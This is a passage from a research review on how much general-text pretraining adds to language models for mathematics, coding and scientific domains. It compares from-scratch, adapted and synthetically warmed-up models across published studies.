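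They also found that, with the same total amount of solutions, mixing them in from the start of training gave a lower loss (1.744) than saving them all for the last fifth (2.411).

Their theory suggests another reason to mix. A model learns to combine facts from worked solutions, but a limited set of solutions uses only some of the facts it will need. To study this, Huang and colleagues built an artificial world of 64 objects with 8 relations between them, where the task was to follow a chain of relations to its end. Some training examples gave a single link, and others followed a whole chain. They left some links out of every training chain, then tested the model on chains that needed those links. The model did better when trained on both kinds of example than on either kind alone.

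For a simplified network in a large world of this kind, they proved that the best weight to give to single links is approximately

1 / (2 − *z* + √(*z*² − *z* + 1)),

where *z* is the length of the chains multiplied by the fraction of links that appear in them. If 70% of links appear, the best weight is about 54% for chains of two steps and 60% for chains of four. Longer reasoning therefore calls for more attention to isolated facts. Mathematics is a lot messier than this, but the result suggests that a restricted corpus needs definitions and reference material as well as solved problems.

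The comparison stayed within mathematics, and even the web pages were mathematical, so a restricted model that keeps technical prose could train on any of the mixtures. The comparison gives no reason to add novels or conversation.

### What does ordinary text add?

Models learn mathematics much more efficiently from mathematical text than from general text. In 2023, Paster and colleagues released *OpenWebMath*, a collection of 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on it. These did better on mathematics than models trained on more than 20 times as much general text. But mathematical web pages are full of ordinary English, and the comparison does not show whether adding general text to the mathematical text would help.

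There is some evidence that ordinary text can contribute to mathematical reasoning even when it contains almost no mathematics. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) asked whether a language model could discover the number zero. They removed pages with mathematical symbols from a collection of web text and turned most numerals into words, so that "50$" became "fifty dollars". They pretrained a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on the remaining text. A second model of the same size had no pretraining.

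Both models then learned single-digit addition and subtraction from 10,000 examples. The digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 or 20, never as a number by itself. Afterwards, neither model could solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0. Two open models with about a billion parameters also failed, although their pretraining data included ordinary arithmetic.

The models improved quickly once sums with zero were added to the training data. With 64 such sums, the pretrained model solved more than 60% of the test problems. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples with zero than the other model to reach the same accuracy. It had learned something useful from the text, possibly from words like "nothing", but Zeng and colleagues did not investigate what it had learned.

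Pretraining on text is a very inefficient way to learn arithmetic. Here it took about 48 billion tokens and reduced the number of short sums needed for training by tens or hundreds, and a computer can easily generate that many. The reduction would matter more for a new mathematical idea with only a handful of known examples, which is closer to the study's aim. The study did not pretrain a model on code for comparison, so it is hard to say whether the benefit came from language or would come from any large and varied body of data.

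Another weakness is that most of these models are very small. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures containing 25% to 45% code, and checked whether the mixtures that raised one test score also raised others. Among tests of school science, the average correlation was 0.24 for the smaller models and 0.50 for the larger ones, so the trade-offs between these skills were weaker in the larger models.

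The study by Fan and colleagues offers little evidence about code itself, because none of its 20 tests was in mathematics and the mixtures with more code also had more reference material and fewer web pages. But it shows that a result can reverse with model size. When Fan and colleagues switched from general web pages to educational ones, the smaller models gained 5.0 points on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and the larger models lost 4.4. (The switch also changed where the code came from, so the web pages may not be the only cause.) Petty, Huang and Zeng all used models with fewer than 400 million parameters for their main experiments. Petty and colleagues note that Aryabumi and colleagues reached similar conclusions about code with models of about 2.8 billion parameters, and the billion-parameter models in the zero study failed just as the small ones did. But Zeng and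 colleagues measured the 48.5% saving only on models the size of GPT-2, and Huang and colleagues ran their sweep only at 150 million parameters.

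## How far can a model get in mathematics and coding with no general pretraining?

A model that starts from random weights and trains only on worked solutions can solve many competition problems. In June 2026, Hassid and colleagues trained such a model to reach about two thirds of the mathematics score of a pretrained model with the same design, and five sixths of its programming score. A short period of training on web text, before the worked solutions, closed much of the remaining gap in the larger models. This text may not have needed to be general, since other researchers have found that training first on even strings of brackets can help a model learn.

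### Worked solutions and nothing else

Hassid and colleagues trained two versions of each of four Qwen2.5 architectures, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. One version started from the Qwen team's pretrained weights and the other from random weights, and both trained on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. They trained separate models for mathematics and programming. The mathematics models used 3.2 million questions with answers from an online forum for competition problems, and the programming models used 2.6 million solutions in Python and C++. The creators of both datasets had removed questions that closely resembled the test problems.

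The mathematics scores below are averages over four competitions of 30 problems each, and LiveCodeBench V5 is a set of 327 competitive programming problems. Each score is the percentage of correct attempts, with ten attempts per problem.

| Parameters | Mathematics, from scratch | Mathematics, pretrained | Gap | LiveCodeBench, from scratch | LiveCodeBench, pretrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
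| 1.5 billion | 24.7 | 38.8 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 49.2 | 14.2 |
| 3 billion | 24.9 | 45.9 | 21.0 | 41.5 | 55.6 | 14.1 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 47.9 | 20.8 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 14.3 |
| 14 billion | 29.0 | 44.8 | 15.8 | 51.0 | 60.3 | 9.3 |

As model size increases, the gap between the pretrained and from-scratch models in mathematics rises from 14 points to 21 and then falls to 16. In programming it stays at 14 until the largest model, where it drops to 9. The drop in programming looks real, because between 7 and 14 billion parameters the from-scratch model gained 6.6 points and the pretrained one only 1.6, and the next version of the test gave almost the same gaps. The fall in mathematics is more doubtful, because 3.1 of the 5 points come from the 14-billion-parameter pretrained model scoring lower than the 7-billion one. The pretrained models may also have been near the limit of what they could learn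 from these solutions, which would make the gap shrink with size even if pretraining were just as useful.

Comparing models of the same size understates the capability lost without general pretraining. In mathematics, the largest from-scratch model scored about 10 points below the smallest pretrained one, which has roughly a ninth as many parameters. In programming, the two scored about the same, at 51.0% and 49.2%.

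Extra attempts make up some of the difference. With five attempts per problem, the largest from-scratch model solved 48.5% of the mathematics problems and 65.9% of the programming problems at least once, more than its pretrained twin solved with one attempt. With five attempts, the twin also improved, to 60.3% and 72.6%. Extra attempts help most when a computer can identify a correct one, such as by testing a program or checking a formal proof.

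Pretraining without the solutions helped much less on these tests. Before any further training, the pretrained 14-billion-parameter model solved 4.3% of the competition problems and 8.8% of the programming problems, even when Hassid and colleagues accepted answers in the wrong format. They gave it no worked examples in the prompt, which disadvantages a model at this stage, but the difference is still very large.

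### A small dose of web text

Hassid and colleagues also tested a small amount of general pretraining. They trained randomly initialized models on 10 billion tokens of general web text from the DCLM collection, about 1/1,800 of the amount used to pretrain Qwen2.5, and then on the same worked solutions.

For the 14-billion-parameter mathematics model, the gap to close was 15.8 points, from 29.0% to 44.8%. Training first on web text raised the score to 42.2%, which closed 13.2 points, or 84%, of the gap. The other results vary a lot.

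| Parameters | Mathematics with web text first | Share of gap closed | LiveCodeBench V5 with web text first | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.8 | none (score fell by 5.9) | 29.7 | none (score fell by 5.3) |
| 3 billion | 30.1 | 25% | 41.6 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 39.2 | 58% | 52.3 | 55% |
| 14 billion | 42.2 | 84% | 53.9 | 31% |

Hassid and colleagues report that the dose closed 25% to 84% of the gap in most configurations. The exceptions were the two smallest models and the 3-billion-parameter programming model. Luo and colleagues found the reverse when they mixed text into code, with only small models benefiting. But they measured how well a model predicts code, while the tests used by Hassid and colleagues require it to read a question in English. Hassid and colleagues also trained on all the web text first instead of mixing it in.

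Hassid and colleagues think the text gave the models better starting weights and some basic English, rather than knowledge of mathematics or programming. The results for the largest mathematics model fit this explanation well. It scored only 2.6 points higher with full pretraining than with 10 billion tokens of ordinary web pages, although full pretraining used 1,800 times as much data. If the model had mainly lacked a large store of facts, the smaller amount of text should not have helped so much.

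They did not test this explanation, and there are others. One is that a general sample of the web contains some mathematics and code. Another is that the web text was fresh, while the models almost certainly saw many of the programming solutions more than once. Dividing 100 billion tokens among 2.6 million solutions gives more than 38,000 tokens each, which is longer than the sequences the models trained on. Huang and colleagues found that some fresh text can stop a model from just memorizing a small set of solutions, and something similar may have happened here.

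Whether the from-scratch models lacked basic English or good starting weights also matters for a restricted model. If they lacked English, textbooks and papers could supply it, and a developer who keeps technical prose would lose little. If they needed better starting weights, artificial data might be enough. Replacing the web pages with 10 billion tokens of mathematics textbooks, or of artificial sequences, could show which they lacked, but Hassid and colleagues tried neither.

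Ten billion tokens is a small amount of text for a language model, but it is equivalent to about 75,000 novels, so a model trained on it is no longer restricted in any strict sense.

### What went into each side of the comparison

The gap between the from-scratch and pretrained models reflects the loss of all pretraining, of which general text was only a part. The Qwen team also used synthetic mathematics and code, which it has not disclosed, as *Echo Chamber* (2025) points out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that Qwen2.5 may have trained on questions joined to their answers, which would have prepared it directly for these tests.

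In that paper's experiments, reinforcement learning barely improved the mathematics scores of Llama-3.2-3B, a general model from Meta. It worked much better after the model had continued pretraining on mathematical text. So a good part of the advantage of Qwen2.5's pretraining may come from mathematics and code, which a restricted model could also be trained on.

The worked solutions bias the comparison the other way, because they came from general models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ wrote the mathematics solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programming solutions, which QwQ checked. How to count this indirect help is a separate question.

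One published answer shows what the 14-billion-parameter from-scratch model learned from the solutions it trained on. The problem asks for every number base *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The model rewrote the two numbers as *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, it concluded that *b* + 7 must divide 56, which gives bases 21 and 49, and then it checked both. The answer is correct and written in fluent, chatty English, with a "Hmm" at the start and a "Wait" before the checks. The model had never trained on a web page or a conversation, and it picked up both the chatty style and the habit of checking from the solutions.

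### One subject at a time

The mathematics models solved almost no programming problems, and the programming models solved almost no mathematics problems, whether or not they had been pretrained. Hassid and colleagues conclude that training on one domain alone is not enough for reasoning to generalize.

The zeros probably exaggerate the problem. Before training on the programming solutions, the pretrained 14-billion-parameter model solved 56.5% of MATH-500, a set of 500 high school problems, when answers in any format counted. Afterwards it solved 0.1%. The model probably still had much of its ability but had learned to answer every question with a program, which the test did not accept.

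The practical lesson for developers is to include examples of every kind of task the model should do. This is already normal practice, and Hassid and colleagues leave mixed training for later work. But needing these examples limits a system meant to do science, because many useful scientific tasks don't come with millions of worked solutions.

### Could reinforcement learning take over?

Reinforcement learning requires a way to check answers, but not worked solutions. The model must already get some answers right, though a low success rate can be enough. If it has a 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.98³², or 48%. Hassid and colleagues write that a model needs a pretraining stage to reach this initial level of success.

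The pretraining before reinforcement learning can be short. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on web pages, mathematics and other text, and applied reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on GSM8K, the set of school problems, from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs that started this early did not improve. After 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning on one solution per problem followed by reinforcement learning.

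Reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder problems in MATH, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. Making the model four times larger raised its score before reinforcement learning, but not the amount that reinforcement learning added. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning data produced a much larger gain. This suggests that mathematical data is what prepares a model for reinforcement learning, but more than half of the original mixture was web text, and they did not try leaving it out.

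Hassid and colleagues' from-scratch models already solve a quarter or more of competition problems, so they should produce plenty of correct attempts for reinforcement learning to reward. Training on worked solutions could then replace pretraining as preparation for reinforcement learning. Hassid and colleagues used only fine-tuning, so they don't know whether reinforcement learning would shrink or widen the gap.

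### Can artificial data take the place of the text?

If web text mainly provides better starting weights, data generated by a program might do the same. In *LIME*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) pretrained small models for formal mathematics on puzzles that contain no mathematical knowledge.

Each puzzle has a rule (such as A \* A + B = C), a list of substitutions (such as *a* for A, *b* for B and *d* + *e* for C) and the result (*a* \* *a* + *b* = *d* + *e*). The model sees two of the three and has to produce the third. Finding the result is a simple form of deduction, while finding the substitutions or the rule means working backwards. The symbols change from one puzzle to the next, so memorizing them does not help.

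Two hours of this preparation on a single graphics processor improved the scores of models that then trained on formal proofs and never saw ordinary text. Scores rose from 20.4% to 26.9% on filling in a missing step in a proof, and from 15.8% to 29.8% on predicting the next lemma in a Lean proof when that lemma had never appeared in training. The gain was only about 2 points on a third set of proofs, where the model without preparation already scored 67.7%.

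Wu and colleagues also pretrained a model on English–German translation, using 40 times as much computation. It scored 17.2% on the missing-step task, worse than a model with no pretraining. Before training the models on proofs, they discarded everything the models had learned about individual symbols or words, so the translation model could carry over only general habits of processing language, and these seem to have made it worse at the task. This is the clearest case of natural-language training harming performance in formal mathematics, but it is a single result for a small model, and sentence pairs for translation are much less varied than web text.

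Later researchers have mostly used artificial data to prepare models for ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on strings of brackets such as ([{])}, in which every bracket must eventually close but pairs may cross. After this training, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on web text. Each token of brackets saved about 17 tokens of text. Random strings made the later training worse, so not every kind of initial training helps.

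*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found that simple exercises, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates, help a model that is then trained on code or mathematics, which is the more relevant case for a restricted model. After 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, a small model needed 33% less Python code to reach the same loss as it would without them. The saving was 14% on a collection of short mathematics problems. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the saving on code was still 25%.

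When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer after the exercises, most of the benefit disappeared, so the exercises do more than set the weights to a convenient size. For code without comments, the most useful weights to keep were in the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. This is some evidence that a better starting point can supply more than basic English.

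The gains on actual problems are much smaller than the savings would lead one to expect. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, a warm-up on program-generated patterns lowered perplexity on mathematical web pages and code by 4% to 5%. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that a given loss corresponds to.) But with 32 attempts per problem, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, and there was no significant gain on HumanEval. The 10 billion tokens of web text had added 13 points to the score of Hassid and colleagues' largest mathematics model. That model was almost nine times larger and was evaluated on different tests, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but no work on artificial data shows a gain close to 13 points on mathematics problems written in English.

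Most of these models were also small and trained briefly. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) extended training on web text to 100 billion tokens after a warm-up on formal logic. Average accuracy on 17 language tasks was 87.4%, against 77.3% without the warm-up. However, they kept only tasks on which at least one model with a warm-up had reached 80%, which favours the warm-up. Perplexity improved by only about 1%.

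*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest test, with models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens. A warm-up on brackets still helped. At 3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on ten tests of general ability by 1.3 points, and in one long run it saved at least 21 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues think the warm-up teaches a model to find a specific earlier item in a long sequence, because the exercises that required this helped, while the only one that didn't, removing duplicates, lowered scores by 7.2 points.

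Jiang and colleagues had found the same exercise helpful. The results may differ because Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens of it, roughly 500 times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed. Jiang and colleagues had also noticed that too much of the exercise can hurt.

Jiang and colleagues measured performance on code and found a clear benefit from the warm-up, although their largest model trained on only 10.5 billion tokens of code and the advantage could fade with more. In the larger study, Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from the later training, leaving 82% code and 18% mathematics, and the benefit fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Jiang's result is the better guide here because Yamaguchi's ten tests did not measure programming or mathematical ability. They covered skills such as reading comprehension and common sense, which a model trained only on code and mathematics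 has little chance to learn with or without a warm-up.

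## Do scientific language models trained from scratch match adapted general models?

A laboratory that wants a language model for biology or chemistry can train one from scratch on scientific text, or take a general model and continue pretraining it on that text. In 2020, a small model trained from scratch on biomedical abstracts did at least as well as the adapted models it was compared with. Scientific models trained from scratch to write whole answers have not repeated this result. But the general models that beat them were usually larger or had far more training, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from general text.

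### What each route offers

Training from scratch lets a developer choose the vocabulary, which is the set of tokens a model splits text into. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) show that BERT, a general model Google released in 2018, splits the drug name naloxone into four tokens and the enzyme name acetyltransferase into seven. A vocabulary built from biomedical abstracts represents each name as a single token and shortens the inputs in the team's 13 tests by 15% to 28%. Gu and colleagues also argue that a model trained on general text first has an unsuitable starting point, from which it may never fully recover.

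An adapted model inherits the general model's abilities and takes much less computing to train than a model built from scratch. Thulke, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches for *ClimateGPT*, a family of models about climate change. Adapting the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 took 157 hours of processor time, while training a model of that size from scratch took more than 14,000. The 157 hours don't include Llama 2's own training, which Meta had already done. The developer of a restricted model can't adapt Llama 2, because it has already learned from the text that the developer wants to exclude.

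### An early win for the specialist

Models like BERT fill in missing words instead of writing text, and developers fine-tune them for one narrow task at a time. Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a BERT-sized model with about 100 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Its closest rival, BioBERT, was first trained on Wikipedia and books as the original BERT, then trained further on PubMed. The team compared the two models on six kinds of task, such as finding disease names in a sentence or identifying which drugs interact.

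They also trained two models to separate the effects of vocabulary, general text and computation.

| Pretraining | Vocabulary | Computation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, then PubMed (BioBERT) | General | Full | 80.34 |
| General text, then PubMed | PubMed | Full | 80.03 |
| PubMed only | PubMed | Half | 80.23 |
| PubMed only (PubMedBERT) | PubMed | Full | 81.16 |

The second and third models had the same amount of PubMed training, so the general text added nothing. With total computation held fixed, replacing the general-text training with more PubMed training raised the score by about a point.

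PubMedBERT's one-point lead over the adapted model with the PubMed vocabulary is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from two tests with small test sets, one of 20 sentence pairs and the other of 140 yes-or-no questions. The two models score about the same on the larger tests. It is safer to conclude that general text made little difference either way, which is still encouraging for a restricted model.

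SciBERT, an earlier model, was also trained from scratch with its own vocabulary, on 3.2 billion words of papers in biomedicine and computer science. It scored 78.86, below the adapted BioBERT. Gu and colleagues blame the computer science papers, which are unlikely to help with biomedical tasks. If they are right, a restricted model meant to cover several sciences could still suffer some of the interference its developer hoped to avoid by leaving out general text.

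These experiments were also unlikely to show much benefit from general text. BERT's general corpus had 3.3 billion words, about as many as the PubMed corpus, so BioBERT had little general training to build on. The team also fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of each task, including more than 25,000 for drug interactions, so no model had to understand an instruction.

### The general models overtake

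Meta's Galactica (2022) and BioMedLM extended the from-scratch approach to models that generate text. BioMedLM has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on biomedical abstracts and articles. *Domain-Specific Pretraining of Language Models* (Kerner, 2024) lists BioMedLM's published scores alongside those of OpenAI's general models. MedMCQA and MedQA contain medical exam questions, PubMedQA has questions about research abstracts, and the last column gives the average score on MMLU's medical and biological subjects.

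| Model | Preparation for the test | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedQA | MMLU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM | Fine-tuned | 57.3 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 51.0 | 71.6 | 44.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4 | None | 73.4 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 92.6 |

BioMedLM beat GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters, on three of the four benchmarks, but only BioMedLM had been trained on the question format. Its loss to GPT-4 is more informative because GPT-4 won without that training, scoring 31 points higher on MedQA.

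But GPT-4 is certainly also a much larger model, trained with much more computation, and its corpus must have included a good deal of medicine. Nobody trained a model of GPT-4's size on biomedical text alone, so the table can't show whether GPT-4 was better at medicine because of general text, such as poems and news reports, or because its developers trained a bigger model for longer.

One comparison in Kerner's collection favours the specialist. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, also fine-tuned for MedMCQA, scored 37.4%, about 20 points below BioMedLM. BioMedLM trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 2 used about 32 times the computation. The result is weaker evidence for domain data than the gap suggests, because fine-tuning seems to have helped Llama 2 very little. The 7-billion-parameter version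 scored 36.6% after seeing just three examples. The scores also come from different papers, and the fine-tuning methods may have been quite different.

### One team, both routes

Thulke and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building 7-billion-parameter models both from scratch and by adapting Llama 2. All the models used Llama 2's design and vocabulary, and the team fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The adapted model was Llama 2 trained further on 4.2 billion tokens of climate text. The two from-scratch models trained on about 320 billion tokens each, with the climate text included for one model and added only afterwards for the other.

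The table gives a weighted average over several climate tests and the score on one of them, Pira, which is multiple choice with five options per question. The table includes two general models that had no climate training.

| Model | Climate average | Pira |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, adapted to climate | 77.1 | 86.6 |
| From scratch, climate text throughout | 46.2 | 17.2 |
| From scratch, climate text afterwards | 42.1 | 17.4 |
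| Pythia-6.9B (general) | 50.8 | 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B (general) | 48.3 | 19.8 |

The adapted model scored 31 points higher than the one trained from scratch. Thulke and colleagues had expected a gap because Llama 2 had trained on more than six times as much text, but they had hoped the quality of their own corpus would make up for it.

Model size can't explain this result, but the amount of training might. Pythia, a general model of almost the same size, also trained on about 300 billion tokens. Without any fine-tuning for instructions or climate, it did only slightly better than the from-scratch models. At this budget, the choice between general and science-oriented text seems to have mattered much less than the difference between 300 billion tokens and 2 trillion.

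The tests also exaggerate the gap. Guessing would score 20% on Pira. The from-scratch models scored slightly below that, and the two general models did little better. A model that knew some climate science would still fail if it couldn't match a question to a lettered answer. The other climate tests mostly involve classifying text, such as deciding whether a tweet supports action on climate change, so they measure reading comprehension at least as much as knowledge of climate science.

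The from-scratch corpus was also not restricted to science. News made up 37.5% of the training data for the better of the two models, followed by scientific publications at 17.9%, books at 16.5% and patents at 15.1%. The climate collection made up 4.1%. The experiment is a good guide for a small team choosing between training from scratch and adapting a general model, and the team that ran it concluded that adaptation was the sensible choice. It is weak evidence about a model trained on science alone with a budget like Llama 2's.

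### How much does the domain training add?

Some results in medicine suggest that extra scientific training might hardly matter when general models are this strong. Kerner reports that HEAL, a version of Llama 2 13B trained on another 14.9 billion tokens of medical data, scored 47.2% on MedQA, compared with 45.5% for the original. It gained two points on PubMedQA.

The climate models gained more, but the benefit shrank as the models got larger. The adapted versions beat Meta's chat versions of Llama 2 by 8.6 points at 7 billion parameters, 6.6 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 70 billion. Thulke and colleagues had no time to tune the training settings for the largest model and think better settings would have helped.

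In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical web pages and saved 18 versions of each during training. They blended each version with its original model so that it would still follow instructions. They tested the blended models on multiple-choice medical questions and had the AI model GPT-5-mini compare their written answers with those of the original models.

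The written answers improved sooner than accuracy on the medical questions. GPT-5-mini's preference for the new models reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy took 3.5 billion. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept improving until the end. Adaptation can therefore make a model sound more expert before it adds much medical knowledge. The difference in timing was not quite statistically significant, since only six models had usable curves for both measures.

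On another test, which used 180 health conversations and marking criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models ended with a higher score than they started with. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions depended mainly on model size.

Other evidence is more favourable to domain training. Doll and colleagues describe a study by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who continued training Qwen2.5 models on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. At every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the specialized models outperformed general ones for the same amount of computation, and the advantage grew with size. The climate models showed the opposite pattern, so the untuned settings are a more plausible explanation for the weak result at 70 billion parameters.

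A general model has usually been trained on a lot of medical text from the web, so adaptation experiments measure the value of adding more. Small gains from adaptation therefore don't mean that scientific text is unimportant. A restricted model is trained on the medical text without the rest of the general data, and none of the adaptation studies tests this.

### Today's scientific models

Developers have largely settled on combining the two kinds of data. They still disagree about whether to start from an existing model.

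| Model | Starting point | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M1 (2025) | Random weights | 20 trillion tokens, mostly general; its medical collection holds over 1 trillion |
| Intern-S1 (2025) | Qwen3-235B, a general model | 5 trillion further tokens, over half scientific |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | Intern-S1 | 6 trillion further tokens of text and captioned images |
| ZGCM-1 (2026) | Random weights | About 4.2 trillion tokens, with web text the largest source, then 0.6 trillion more specialized |

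*Baichuan-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company Baichuan, argues for training from scratch because adapting a finished model often fails to capture the full depth of medical knowledge. But the model's 20 trillion training tokens include web pages in about 30 languages and 2 trillion tokens of code. The team kept the share of medical text low for the first 12 trillion tokens and raised it later, on the grounds that "medical capabilities build upon general capabilities". Baichuan thus used training from scratch to control when the model saw medical text, whereas Gu and colleagues had defended it in 2020 as a way to keep general text out.

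The Shanghai AI Laboratory adapted a general model because general progress did not seem to be enough for science. Its report *Intern-S1* (2025) notes that successive open models had improved quickly on popular tests of mathematics and general knowledge, while their scores on three tests of chemistry and materials science had stayed flat. To adapt the model, the laboratory continued training it on a corpus with over 2.5 trillion tokens of science. It reports that the resulting model beat the leading closed models of the time at planning chemical syntheses and predicting which crystals are stable.

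Developers no longer have to give up general text to get tokens suited to scientific data, which also weakens the case for training from scratch. Intern-S1's tokenizer detects molecular formulas and protein sequences and splits each by its own rules, fitting up to 70% more characters into each token than other models' tokenizers do. It can also represent the letter C differently in a molecule, in DNA and as an exam answer. Baichuan took a simpler approach and merged a general vocabulary with a medical one.

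*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) warns that mixing scientific and general data directly can cause "negative transfer", in which learning one makes a model worse at the other. To reduce it, the team rewrote tables from chemical databases as ordinary sentences and varied the wording of the questions. The report says that the resulting trillion-parameter model outperforms specialist models on several scientific tasks, even when the training data are similar. It credits both the joint training and the model's larger size. A restricted model could be as large, but it would lack the joint training.

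The laboratory has since tried to avoid interference altogether. According to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), developers can add scientific specialization to a model with 397 billion parameters while leaving its original weights frozen, so the model keeps its general abilities.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) is a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for mathematics and for finding information with search tools. The Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute in China developed it and openly released the weights, training code and data. It scored 75.0% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 97.1% on MATH-500. These scores are far above those of Hassid and colleagues' from-scratch models, which solved at most 29% of problems from comparable competitions. But like Baichuan-M1, ZGCM-1 is not a restricted model. Even its later, more specialized training used only about 20% code and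 20% mathematics, and the team kept replaying some of the earlier general data.

The ZGCM team also found that fine-tuning only on examples of tool use gave worse results than mixing in general instructions. They attribute this to tool use depending on reasoning and on following precise constraints. The general instructions included mathematics, science and code as well as dialogue, so a restricted model could also have been trained on much of them.

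### When should the domain data come in?

Adapting a general model puts the scientific text last in training, and one experiment suggests that this makes the text less useful. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) compared two training schedules for models with a billion parameters. Both schedules trained on 200 billion tokens and ended with fine-tuning on 300 million tokens from one domain. One used only general text before fine-tuning, while the other also mixed the same domain text into pretraining, repeating it as needed to make up 0.1% to 5% of the tokens.

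Early exposure to domain data lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These improvements are small, but models with early exposure matched the late schedule's best loss with 1.75, 1.56 and 1.40 times fewer pretraining tokens, respectively. For proofs, a model with early exposure outperformed one three times its size that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. Early exposure also raised accuracy on multiple-choice versions of MATH problems by up to 6 points.

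Baek and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text instead of learning from it. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on domain text, and its loss on new domain text starts rising after about five passes. During pretraining, the general text mixed in with the domain text prevents this. When the music collection made up 5% of the pretraining text, the model went through it about 33 times, yet it overfitted less during later fine-tuning than a model that hadn't been trained on the collection before.

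With very little domain text, though, adding it early in pretraining can hurt performance. For 30 million tokens of music, waiting until the last tenth of pretraining worked better, and 3 million tokens were repeated too many times even then.

Thulke and colleagues' comparison of climate models can't separate the effect of training on climate text earlier from the effect of training on more of it. The model trained on climate text throughout scored 46.2, and the one given it only after initial training scored 42.1. These scores seem to favor earlier training, but the first model was trained on 13 billion tokens of climate text, counting repeats, and the second on only 4.2 billion.

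Two further studies found that general text remains useful late in training, even when the only goal is the specialist task. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compared small models that switched entirely to code or mathematics with models that kept general text in the mixture. After fine-tuning, the models that kept general text were better even at code and mathematics. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), adding general text back during fine-tuning reduced the amount of target data needed for the same performance by a factor of up to 1.87.

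This seems to conflict with the PubMedBERT result, where general text gave no benefit. The amount of domain data probably explains the difference. PubMedBERT had about 31 words of biomedical text per parameter, while Baek and colleagues' models had 0.3 tokens of domain text, roughly a hundredth as much. Gu and colleagues themselves argued that text from other domains helps when domain text is scarce, but that biomedicine has plenty, with over 30 million abstracts.

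If general text mainly prevents memorization, other technical text might also prevent it, as mathematical web pages seem to have done for Huang and colleagues' small model. Baek and colleagues used only general text as filler, so their experiments don't show whether a chemistry model would have learned just as much if the filler had been physics papers and code.

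## Does natural language improve models of molecules, proteins and genomes?

Some of the most useful AI models in science were trained on protein sequences, DNA or molecular structures, with almost no prose. They can predict how a protein folds, identify harmful mutations and design proteins that work in the laboratory. A restricted model could do all of this. Language does help with some tasks. Starting from a language model's weights modestly improved the design of drug-like molecules. By November 2026, OpenAI's general models had caught up with specialist models on several protein design tests, although they were still weak at predicting structure.

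### What the models read

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. DNA needs only four letters. Chemists write small molecules in a notation called SMILES, in which OCCO stands for the main ingredient of antifreeze. A model can learn from these strings the way a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter or filling in missing ones. Other models work with atomic coordinates, the positions of a molecule's atoms in space.

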